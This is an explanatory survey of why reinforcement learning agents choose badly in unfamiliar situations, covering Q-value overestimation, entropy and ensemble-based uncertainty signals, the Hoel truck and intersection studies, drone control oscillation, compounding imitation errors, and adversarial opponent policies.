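An agent that chooses by Q-value picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose that all ten of the truck's actions are worth exactly 5 in some state. The agent has tried nine of them often enough to estimate their values correctly. It has never tried the tenth, and the error in its estimate for that action follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The agent picks the untried action whenever that estimate is too high, and otherwise picks one of the other nine. The highest of the ten estimates therefore averages 5.8, although every action is worth 5.

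Training then spreads the error to earlier states, because the update for each one uses the highest Q-value in the next state. The extra 0.8 therefore enters the target for whatever action led there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation selects the optimistic error and later updates propagate it.

The effect is easiest to study in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try actions itself. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error. They proved that an agent that stores its Q-values in a table learns the correct values for an altered environment, where every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 0 and every recorded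 action in some state has a value of −3, the agent will prefer an untried action. If the table starts at −10, it won't. The choice depends on a number an engineer set before training.

Another theorem in the same paper gives an exact version of the second premise, for values instead of actions. In an environment without randomness, if a policy takes only actions that are in the record, the record gives correct values for it under every possible reward function. If the policy takes any other action, the estimate is wrong for at least one reward function.

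Fujimoto and colleagues also trained neural-network agents on records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same million steps, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

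The problem also occurs when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, as in Atari games, rather than from a continuous range, as in Hopper. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms that learned from records of a single policy playing several Atari games. The algorithms did worse than both that policy and an agent that could play the games itself. The strongest were those whose value estimates stayed stable.

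Training only on good behaviour can make the choice of action less certain. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this in a small problem with 500 states and 500 actions. When the recorded actions varied by up to 0.05 around the best one, the Q-network learned nearly the same value for every action, including the bad ones, because the data contained no bad actions for comparison. When the estimates are this close, a small error is enough to change which action ranks highest.

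### Values that rise towards the edge

Two studies connect these failures to the straight-line growth of ReLU networks. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained Q-networks on four datasets of simulated control tasks. Training used only recorded actions and took no maximum over actions, so inflated values could not build up as described above. The researchers then looked for the action with the highest Q-value in each state. These actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 of the largest possible size, compared with between 0.62 and 0.84 for the recorded actions.

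Straight-line growth would produce this result, because an estimate that is rising where the data end keeps rising and reaches its maximum at the boundary. An extreme action is sometimes the right one, so these figures show which actions the estimates led the robot to choose, not how badly it performed. They also concern new actions in recorded states. The action enters the network as a handful of numbers, whereas Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs such as images. The estimates could still drift to the constant when the unfamiliar part is a camera image.

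Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, had earlier found that the preferred action always moved to the border of the action set during training. They also explained how Q-value estimates can grow without limit. Suppose an update raises the Q-value of a recorded action by 1 and, because the network generalises, also raises the highest Q-value in the next state by 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target rises by 1.188. The estimate is now further below its target, so the next update raises both the estimate and the target again. They call this self-excitation. In one experiment, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step.

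Their remedy was layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard size. It prevented the divergence, even when the agents had only 1% of the usual data. But it does not stop agents from choosing extreme actions. In the 2025 experiment, the preferred actions of networks with layer normalisation still averaged between 0.94 and 0.99 of the maximum size.

### Correction by experience and by caution

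The offline results may not apply to an agent that learns by acting, because such an agent can correct its overestimates. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, receives a lower reward than expected and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help, because it leads the agent to explore what is unfamiliar. But the correction works only while the agent is still learning, and only in situations that its training environment contains. The truck's simulator never produced a stopped vehicle, so no low reward could correct the values for that state, and the weights no longer changed after deployment.

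In the offline experiments, the agent also has some familiar actions to choose from. In a state unlike any it has visited, every action is untried, so all ten of the truck's Q-values are extrapolations. The agent still takes the action with the highest value.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually respond by forcing the estimates down where data are missing. The 2025 paper trains its network to assign the lowest possible value to made-up examples of impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, and combines this with layer normalisation and larger rewards. The agent then chooses among actions for which it has evidence, but the lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the method pushes the estimates outside the data towards zero even though the true values continue to rise there.

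A similar remedy works for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a standard reward model gave increasingly inflated scores as its inputs became less familiar, while a version whose unfamiliar training examples all had low rewards did not.

Lowering the value estimate of every unfamiliar action also penalizes the untried actions that are better than anything in the record. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes overestimation as a critical challenge for offline learning, but tries to tell good untried actions from bad ones. Its method uses a model of the environment to predict the state an untried action leads to. The action receives a bonus if that state resembles the recorded ones and its value is at least as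 high as that of the state the best recorded action leads to. Otherwise, the action receives a penalty. However, the environment model is trained on the same record, so its predictions for untried actions are also extrapolations.

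## Why a confident action does not mean a familiar situation

A trained network computes action probabilities or Q-values to choose an action. An observer cannot tell from these numbers alone how much experience lies behind the action, because they also depend on the rewards, the training settings and chance. They sometimes become less decisive in unfamiliar conditions, as the outputs of Hein and colleagues' networks did on random noise within the normal pixel range. If this always happened, the numbers could serve as a warning without any extra work, and the third premise would be false.

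### What policy entropy measures

Policy entropy is a single number for how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −(p(1) log p(1) + … + p(n) log p(n))

With three actions and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1.10 when each has a third. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11.

A policy's entropy depends partly on how much the reward differs between actions. Suppose a truck can pass a slow car on either side, and both sides lead to the same return. Training favors neither side, so the policy may still give each a probability of 0.5 after a million such cases. If passing on the left usually caused a collision, the same amount of experience would push the probability of passing on the right close to 1.

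Developers also raise entropy on purpose. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) explains that training algorithms often include a bonus for entropy, which keeps the agent exploring and stops it from settling on one action too early. Maximum-entropy methods make this bonus part of the goal. With a short list of actions, the best policy under such a method chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight on entropy. If one of two actions is worth 10 and the other 8, the better action has a probability of 0.88 when α is 1 and 0.55 when α is 10, even though the agent knows the same thing about the two values in both cases.

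Without such a bonus, a policy can come to favor one action strongly by chance. If two actions earn equal reward, the agent may choose one more often early in training. Training then reinforces that action more, so the agent chooses it even more often. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simple problem with a single repeated choice, that two standard policy-gradient algorithms end with little diversity unless a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. With the penalty, good options keep their original relative probabilities. If two equally good options start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the first is still three times as likely after training, only because the starting policy favored it.

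Language-model agents have the same problem. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes entropy falling during reinforcement learning as performance rises. *STAPO* (2026) criticises raw entropy as a measure of confidence because it also depends on how complex the agent's current state is.

Q-values are no better as a sign of experience. The gap between the two highest values measures how much the choice between those actions matters. On an open road, slowing slightly for one second makes almost no difference, so an agent with perfect knowledge might assign a value of 50.0 to keeping its speed and 49.8 to slowing. A large gap can likewise come from the network extrapolating beyond its training data.

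Some agents learn a whole distribution of possible returns for each action, but this distribution measures the spread of outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), not the agent's lack of experience. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that is flipped 10,000 times and gives equal numbers of heads (1) and tails (0). The distribution of outcomes has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and more flips will not narrow it. The observer's uncertainty about the coin's bias, which does reflect lack of experience, has shrunk to a narrow range around 0.5.

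### Familiar or not, decisive or not

Because experience and decisiveness can vary separately, a driving agent can face any of four combinations:

| | One action clearly preferred | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A slower car is ahead and traffic fills the other lanes, so the agent brakes. | A slower car is ahead and the lanes on both sides are clear, so the agent could pass on either side. |
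| **Unfamiliar** | A stopped car is ahead on a highway where all traffic moved during training, and the agent keeps its speed. | Mud covers the camera, and the network gives every action about the same probability. |

An alarm that sounds when entropy is high would go off for the muddy camera. It would also go off for the harmless choice between two clear lanes, but not for the stopped car. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the stopped car produces lower entropy than the clear lanes do.

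A decisive action in an unfamiliar situation can also be correct. An agent that has learned to brake for slow cars might brake just as firmly for a fallen tree. The decision would be good and the policy's entropy low, even though the agent had no experience with trees.

### A test of entropy as a warning

Entropy could still be useful if it were usually higher in unfamiliar states. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues argue that acting well mostly means acting non-randomly, so training should lower entropy in the states an agent meets and leave it higher elsewhere. They tested this in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They trained 40 agents, each on its own set of four levels, and kept the eight whose scores had converged at the maximum. They counted states from an agent's four training levels as familiar and states from newly generated levels as unfamiliar.

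The paper scores each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar state a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The entropy of the fully trained policy had a median AUROC of 0.63 across the eight agents, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors that learned from the training states directly had higher medians, from 0.65 to 0.69. The abstract calls policy entropy "highly competitive" with these three. The best version of policy entropy had the highest median of all, 0.74, but it used the policy as it stood after the first of 150 training updates.

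A developer would deploy the fully trained policy, so 0.63 is the relevant figure for the third premise. Entropy fell during training, as the researchers had predicted, but the trained policy's entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar levels less well than the early policy's. They suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that help it score, which may be less useful for detecting whether a level is new. A developer could save the early network and run it alongside the agent as a detector, but its entropy would not measure the confidence of the policy choosing the actions.

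The test may also somewhat underrate entropy as a signal. A new CoinRun level contains the same kinds of obstacles as the old ones, so an agent that handles it correctly has good reason to be confident, but the scoring counts that confidence as a missed detection. Sedlmeier and colleagues call this an open question. An ideal signal would distinguish new states that the policy can handle from those it cannot.

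### Measuring disagreement between networks

A more direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their outputs. The outputs should be similar where the training data determine the answer and differ where the answer depends on the networks' initial weights.

The networks in an ordinary ensemble can agree even about states for which none of them has data. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where the agent has never received a reward. Every network may learn to predict zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited.

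Their remedy is to add a fixed random network, called a prior, to each member of the ensemble:

1. Create K networks with different random weights. These are the parts that will learn.
2. Give each one its own second network, also with random weights, which training never changes.
3. Define each member's Q-value as the sum of its two parts, Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + βpₖ(s, a), where fₖ learns, pₖ is the fixed prior and β sets the prior's strength.
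4. Train each sum on its own random selection of the agent's experience.
5. Compare the K sums whenever the agent has to act.

Suppose an action in a familiar state is worth 5, and two members' priors contribute 2 and −1 there. Training adjusts the members' adjustable parts to output 3 and 6, so both sums equal 5. In an unfamiliar state, the priors might contribute 4 and −3, while the adjustable parts, which haven't been trained to cancel those values, output 3.5 and 5.5. The sums are then 7.5 and 2.5, and the difference between them is a sign that the state may be unfamiliar.

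Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with bell-curve noise, a version of this procedure draws samples from the exact Bayesian posterior, the range of answers that remain plausible given the data and the starting assumptions. They do not prove this for deep networks.

Dropout is an alternative that needs less computation because it uses only one network. It switches off some of the network's units at random, computes an answer, repeats this many times and measures the spread of the answers. However, Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves this spread unchanged, so an agent with a fixed dropout rate cannot distinguish seeing something once from seeing it a thousand times.

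In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles with a form of dropout that has a learned rate, using a small grid maze and a simulated lunar lander. After training, they moved the start, the goal or the landing pad gradually away from its usual place. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most unfamiliar states and raises few false alarms. The ensembles scored between 0.674 and 0.958 in the maze, did better as the changes grew, and reached 0.903 on the lander. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the maze and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. In one comparison, its uncertainty fell sharply even as the agent's return dropped. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises research outside reinforcement learning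 that also ranks ensembles above dropout on unfamiliar inputs.

### The truck that braked because its networks disagreed

For their truck study, Hoel and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks with random priors, alongside a standard agent with one network. Both trained on a three-lane highway with 25 cars whose desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. For each action, the researchers measured the ensemble's disagreement as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean. Ten Q-values with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.5 have a coefficient of 0.01.

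When the test traffic resembled the training traffic, the coefficient for the chosen action settled at about 0.01 after four million training steps, with little spread, so the researchers set a threshold of 0.02. The ensemble agent chooses from the actions whose coefficient is below this threshold and takes the one with the highest average Q-value. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

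Both agents learned to drive without collisions in ordinary test traffic, although the standard agent occasionally crashed later in training. Those tests were of little use in predicting what happened when a car was stopped 300 metres ahead. The truck was travelling at 25 metres per second in the right-hand lane, and slower vehicles in the centre lane kept it from changing lanes. The stopped car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range after four seconds, and the standard agent braked, but too late.

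The reason is probably the difference in braking distance. A truck braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, closes 50 metres of the gap to a car moving at 15 metres per second before it matches the car's speed. To stop for a stationary car, it needs 312 metres at the same braking rate, which is more than the sensors' range, or 78 metres if it brakes hard. An agent that had learned when to start slowing for moving cars would start far too late for a stopped one.

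The networks in the ensemble had not learned the right response either. While the stopped car was still far away, their highest average Q-value was for keeping the current speed, which Hoel and colleagues report would have led to a crash. But as soon as the car came within range, the networks' disagreement exceeded the 0.02 threshold for every available action, including hard braking. The researchers had written a rule that made the truck brake hard in such cases, and it stopped in time. This result doesn't show whether hard braking is a safe default in other situations.

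In another scenario, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second while a slow vehicle blocked the truck's own lane. The standard agent moved left to overtake, and the speeding car could not brake in time. The ensemble also gave its highest Q-values to changing lanes, but its disagreement was above 0.025 for that action and about 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently. The truck therefore braked gently and overtook once the car had passed. Because disagreement was measured for each action, the truck could reject only the actions that lacked support, whereas a single alarm for the whole situation would have triggered hard braking. The margins were narrow, and a slightly higher threshold might have permitted the collision.

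Oncoming vehicles produced much clearer warnings, with disagreement consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

The paper's input table shows how far these situations were from training. When the truck is travelling at 25 metres per second, the network receives a scaled relative speed of −1.25 for the stopped car, compared with −0.5 for the slowest car in training. The speeding car's value is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the fastest car in training. An oncoming car's value is −2, even at only 15 metres per second. The researchers scaled the inputs to lie between −1 and 1, so all three situations contain a number outside the intended range.

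The study demonstrates detection on fairly easy cases, since a range check on one input could also have flagged them. Hoel and colleagues present individual scenarios and report no detection rate across many unfamiliar ones. Still, the results show that comparing ten sets of Q-values gave a usable warning, even though the same Q-values favoured a fatal action.

### Choosing a threshold without unfamiliar data

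Hoel and colleagues set their threshold using familiar traffic, because a developer has no sample of all the situations that training left out. A developer can use familiar data to estimate how often an alarm will sound unnecessarily, but not how many unfamiliar situations will fall below the threshold.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues instead set the threshold one standard deviation above the average uncertainty on the training data. If those uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar cases would exceed it. That rate might be tolerable for a program that logs unusual states, but a truck that braked hard in 16% of ordinary situations would be useless.

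A threshold from one task also does not carry over to another. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales ensemble disagreement because the typical amount of disagreement depends on the task. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as in the truck study, removes some of this dependence. However, an action whose good and bad consequences nearly cancel has a mean Q-value near zero, so it can look unfamiliar even if the networks agree closely. For example, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.01 when the mean is 50 and 0.5 when the mean is 1.

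### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clusters of points with gaps between them. In the gaps, both an ordinary ensemble and one with the usual random ReLU priors were confident and inaccurate. *UNIQ* describes ensemble disagreement as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions that training did not cover, but these results make that hard to accept as a general rule.

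The researchers attribute the priors' failure to their shape. Random ReLU networks were close to straight lines over the range they examined. Suppose a prior is the line 2 + 0.3x and the training data lie near x = 0 and x = 10. The adjustable network learns to cancel the prior at both ends. If it is also roughly straight between them, it cancels the prior at x = 5, even though there are no data there. The same happens for every other member of the ensemble, so their predictions all agree at x = 5, even if the true curve bends sharply there.

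Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU priors with sums of randomly chosen cosine waves, which keep varying inside the gaps. They tested an ordinary ensemble, ReLU priors and wave priors on eight standard datasets, including measurements of concrete, wine and power plants, after removing the middle third of the data along one input. They measured how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar points from removed points with unusually large prediction errors. The average AUROC was 0.734 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.749 with ReLU priors and 0.844 with wave priors. The ordinary ensemble therefore gave a badly predicted point less uncertainty than a familiar one in about a quarter of comparisons. On the power-plant data, its AUROC was 0.557, compared with 0.907 for the wave priors.

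But the wave priors were worse at ranking errors by size. The average correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.176, compared with 0.304 for the ordinary ensemble. Someone also has to choose how quickly the waves vary, and the best setting differed between tasks. The researchers caution that their smoothness assumption may not suit inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

These results concern ordinary prediction. Learning Q-values adds a problem, because each network's training target includes its own estimate for the next state, and that estimate includes the prior. The difference between the prior's values in the current and next states then acts like random noise in the reward. In a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that standard training produced nearly the same uncertainty in states the policy visited often and states it rarely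 reached. They obtained a clearer difference by training separate networks to learn the reward, cancel the prior and pass the remaining uncertainty back to earlier states, but the value estimates were still poor in parts of the rarely visited region.

The truck and lander ensembles did distinguish unfamiliar situations, so standard training does not always erase the signal. Those tests used speeds or positions outside their usual range, whereas the gap experiments removed data from the middle of the range. A driving agent can meet this kind of gap when several ordinary events coincide in a way that never happened in training, a case the truck study did not test.

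Larger networks in an ensemble may also agree too readily because they compute similar functions. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensemble members became more alike as the networks grew. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that process data about connected objects. Separately trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on data unlike their training data, even as their errors grew. Neither result comes from a reinforcement learning agent, but both undermine the assumption that different starting weights guarantee different answers.

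Agreement can also be misleading when the agent cannot observe the danger. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble that predicts a car's next observation. If a parked lorry hides another vehicle and the visible part of the scene is easy to predict, the ensemble's members may agree on the next observation, but their agreement contains no information about the hidden vehicle.

### Recent versions and their cost

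Since at least 2020, researchers have combined ensembles with networks that learn a distribution of returns, in order to separate lack of experience from chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble in which each member predicts such a distribution. The variance between members' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty (lack of experience), and the variance of their averaged distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty (chance). If every member predicts an even chance of 0 or 10, the members agree and only the aleatoric uncertainty is large. If half of them predict exactly 0 and the others exactly 10, the epistemic uncertainty is large. The aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, because the method averages the predicted values at each rank and gets exactly 5 every time.

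Two driving systems use related measures. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares the return distributions from several output layers that share one encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives each ensemble member a fixed random prior and a different subset of the data, much as Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018.

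Hoel and colleagues trained both agents for five million steps on the same desktop computer, which took 72 hours for the ensemble of ten networks and 36 hours for the standard agent. The ensemble took only twice as long because the computer updated its networks in parallel. Hoel and colleagues also cite an earlier implementation with an overhead of 20%.

In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and Oren (2025) train one network, instead of an ensemble, to match a fixed random network and use the remaining error as the measure of uncertainty. They report that this performed as well as large ensembles on difficult offline tasks that combined several goals, with much less computation. They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value networks. In that limit, the measured uncertainty is therefore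 zero wherever all the ensemble's members would have agreed on a wrong value.

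## How forced actions fail in physical control

A wrong action in an unfamiliar situation can look ordinary. A driving agent may pull out at a junction just as it did thousands of times in training, but into a gap that is too short. Other failures are easier to see, such as motor commands that jump between their limits, or a simulated robot that falls over because its opponent is lying on the ground. Most measurements of these failures come from simulation, and the best hardware measurements come from a small drone.

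### An ordinary command at the wrong moment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained agents to drive a simulated vehicle across an intersection. Up to four other vehicles approached on the crossing road, with desired speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. Four times a second, each agent chose to take the way (drive as if the road were empty), give way or follow one of the other vehicles. It earned 1 point for reaching the far side and lost 1 for a collision, with small penalties for jerky driving.

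The researchers then tested the trained agents with the other vehicles' speed set between 10 and 20 metres per second. At speeds outside the trained range, the standard agent, which had a single Q-network, collided with other vehicles. In one test, it drove out in front of a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second, and they crashed.

A habit that was sensible in training can cause such a crash. Suppose the agent needs three seconds to clear the crossing point, and another car is 40 metres from that point. The car arrives after 5 seconds at 8 metres per second, after 3.3 seconds at 12, and after 2 seconds at 20. An agent trained only on the two lower speeds could learn that 40 metres is always enough, because in training it always was. The agent's input included every vehicle's speed, but it had no experience of how a speed of 20 metres per second affected its chances of crossing safely.

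*Ensemble Quantile Networks* describes a similar test with a 12-metre truck. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 metres per second in training and up to 25 in the tests. An ensemble agent that acted without an uncertainty threshold collided significantly more often as speeds rose, including once with a car travelling at 23 metres per second. A strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but more episodes ran out of time before the truck had crossed.

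Not all collisions in these simulations come from unfamiliarity. In dense traffic at the trained speeds, a standard agent collided in 4.0% of episodes. In sparse traffic with a blocked view, it collided in 10.7%, because it kept driving at full speed where its view was blocked. Crossing cars were so rare that this gave the highest average return. An agent trained to give more weight to bad outcomes collided in only 0.1% of episodes in the same conditions, though it took about 24 seconds to cross instead of 16. Only the rise in collisions above the trained speeds is evidence about unfamiliar situations.

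Crashes are also more likely in the simulator than on a road, because its crossing cars ignored the truck and real drivers would normally brake for it. The researchers chose this setting to make differences between policies easier to measure, so the collision rates are useful for comparing agents but not for predicting accidents.

### Commands that swing between extremes

With continuous commands, an agent can also push in the right direction but much too hard. Suppose a drone's controller responds to a tilt error e with the command tanh(50e). An error of 0.05 gives a command of 0.99, which is nearly full power, and an error of −0.05 gives nearly full power in the opposite direction. If the motors respond with a slight delay, the correction lasts too long and tips the drone past level. The controller then issues an equally strong command the other way.

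*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of oscillating commands on a real four-rotor drone. A pilot set how fast the drone should rotate, and the controller determined the motor commands. The researchers flew the drone with the best agent from an earlier project, Neuroflight, and compared it with a PID controller, a standard formula based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The agent had been trained in simulation with a reward designed to encourage smooth control.

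The agent followed the pilot's commands almost as accurately as the PID controller, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 5.01. But it drew an average of 22.87 amps, compared with 8.07 for the PID controller. Neuroflight agents sent the motors rapidly oscillating signals, which could overheat them or make the drone unflyable.

Mysore and colleagues suspect that the agent had adapted too closely to the simulator and that the change to real hardware then disrupted its control. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) likewise describes Neuroflight's control as smooth in simulation and oscillating in flight. The measurements support this only in part. Mysore and colleagues scored the roughness of each controller's commands by combining the size and frequency of their oscillations. The Neuroflight agent scored 3.23 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, but the PID controller's score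 rose by about the same proportion, from 0.29 to 0.4. The agent's commands were already about eleven times as rough as the PID controller's in simulation.

Another set of agents in the same study provides better evidence for the effect of new hardware. Their training penalised only large changes between consecutive commands, and their average roughness was 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about twenty times as high. Agents can also oscillate without unfamiliar hardware. In a simple simulated task with no noise or complicated dynamics, agents learned to switch between extreme commands where gentle ones would have been ideal.

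To fix this, the researchers added a second penalty, for choosing different commands in similar states. Agents trained with both penalties drew 4.86 amps, less than the PID controller, but followed the pilot less accurately, with an average error of 9.28 degrees per second.

A more common fix is to smooth the commands with a filter between the controller and the motors. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on the simple task, one type of filter caused a complete loss of control. The network had trained without a filter, so adding one changed how the system responded to its commands and put the network in an unfamiliar situation.

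More recent work on drones still reports the problem. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control* (2024) gives the example of a policy that jumps from maximum thrust to zero in one step. This may cause no immediate trouble in a simulator, but a real quadrotor cannot do it. Rewarding smoothness discourages such jumps but can also prevent the agile manoeuvres that difficult tasks require. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) says that rapid motor oscillation, which can cause overheating and mechanical failure, is a major challenge for policies transferred from simulation.

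Videos of humanoid robots suggest something similar, but they are much weaker evidence. VnExpress, in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reported on a clip of a Unitree H1 humanoid flailing its limbs. Its operator blamed human error, saying his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If the policy had only ever controlled a robot standing on a floor, its balancing movements would not have had their usual effect, and it might have responded with stronger ones. But nobody has independently verified the clip, and a full-body policy isn't necessarily trained with reinforcement learning. New Atlas discusses a clip of an H1 with its head tethered to a stand. The robot may have registered a fall and made violent corrections, but the manufacturer had not confirmed this explanation.

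### How one error leads to the next

Because each action shapes what the agent observes next, errors can compound. If a car drifts 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane, the agent gets a view of the road that was rare in training. It then steers a little worse, and the car drifts further.

The best-known estimate of what this costs comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it in the following form. Let ε be the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. If a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

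J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most 1, because the learner would make one mistake on average. The square appears because the learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

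With these numbers, the bound of 100 is also the highest possible cost over 100 steps, so it rules nothing out. The true cost may be much lower. If the learner never recovered from its first mistake, with a cost of 1 for that step and every later one, the expected cost would be about 37. But Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so the quadratic growth is not just a product of loose mathematics.

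Drift does much less harm when mistakes are easy to repair. A second theorem in the paper bounds the extra cost by uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

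Neither theorem gives a number for a reinforcement learning agent in an unfamiliar situation. Such an agent has no expert to copy, so one would have to compare it with the best possible policy instead. That calculation would still need the agent's error rate in the new conditions, which its performance in training does not provide.

Reinforcement learning also prevents some of this drift, because an agent that learns by acting can practise recovering from its own errors. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, gives imitation learners a similar advantage by having the expert supply the right action for states the learner has reached. This protection covers only the training conditions. If a car's tyres grip less than they ever did in the simulator, normal steering can start a skid that the agent has never practised correcting.

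For continuous commands, errors can grow even faster than the square of the number of steps. A learner almost never reproduces an expert's steering angle exactly, so counting mismatches would give an error rate of nearly 100% even if every angle was within a tenth of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore analyses the size of the errors. It proves that, for some tasks, the learner's error when it acts exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, 1 millimetre would become nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

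Their main result applies even to systems in which disturbances die out if nobody intervenes. The proof uses two such systems, and the learner's data does not show which one it is controlling. Each system has its own expert, whose policy keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Commanding nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce what the expert does. A learner that imitates the data closely with a smooth, fixed rule will destabilise one of the two systems, which may be the one it is controlling. In a simulation of a system designed to be difficult, random commands or none at all gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

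The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation, because it depends on the form of the policy, not the algorithm that produced it. It does not cover agents that can interact with their environment during training. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied expert data can limit the growth, provided that the expert's policy is smooth and stabilises the system. In their simulations, carrying out several commands in a row before choosing new ones helped. However, for some tasks in which the system is unstable by itself, no policy learned only from recorded demonstrations avoids the exponential growth.

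### Opponents that create strange observations

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for failures that another agent can cause just by how it moves. In one game, a simulated humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze its policy and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for beating this runner.

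The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The blocker won 86% of the games this way, while a normal blocker won 47%.

To test whether seeing the opponent was responsible, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the new blocker. With the same change, it did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of its games.

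Most unfamiliar opponents did not cause this kind of failure. Blockers that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of the games. Such opponents also won less than 1% of sumo matches between humanoids, but they won 30% to 50% of penalty shoot-outs. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of their agents coped with unfamiliar observations unless someone had optimised those observations against them. The activity inside the agents' networks was nearly as unusual with a random opponent as with the trained one, so a measure of unfamiliarity alone would not have predicted which opponent would win.

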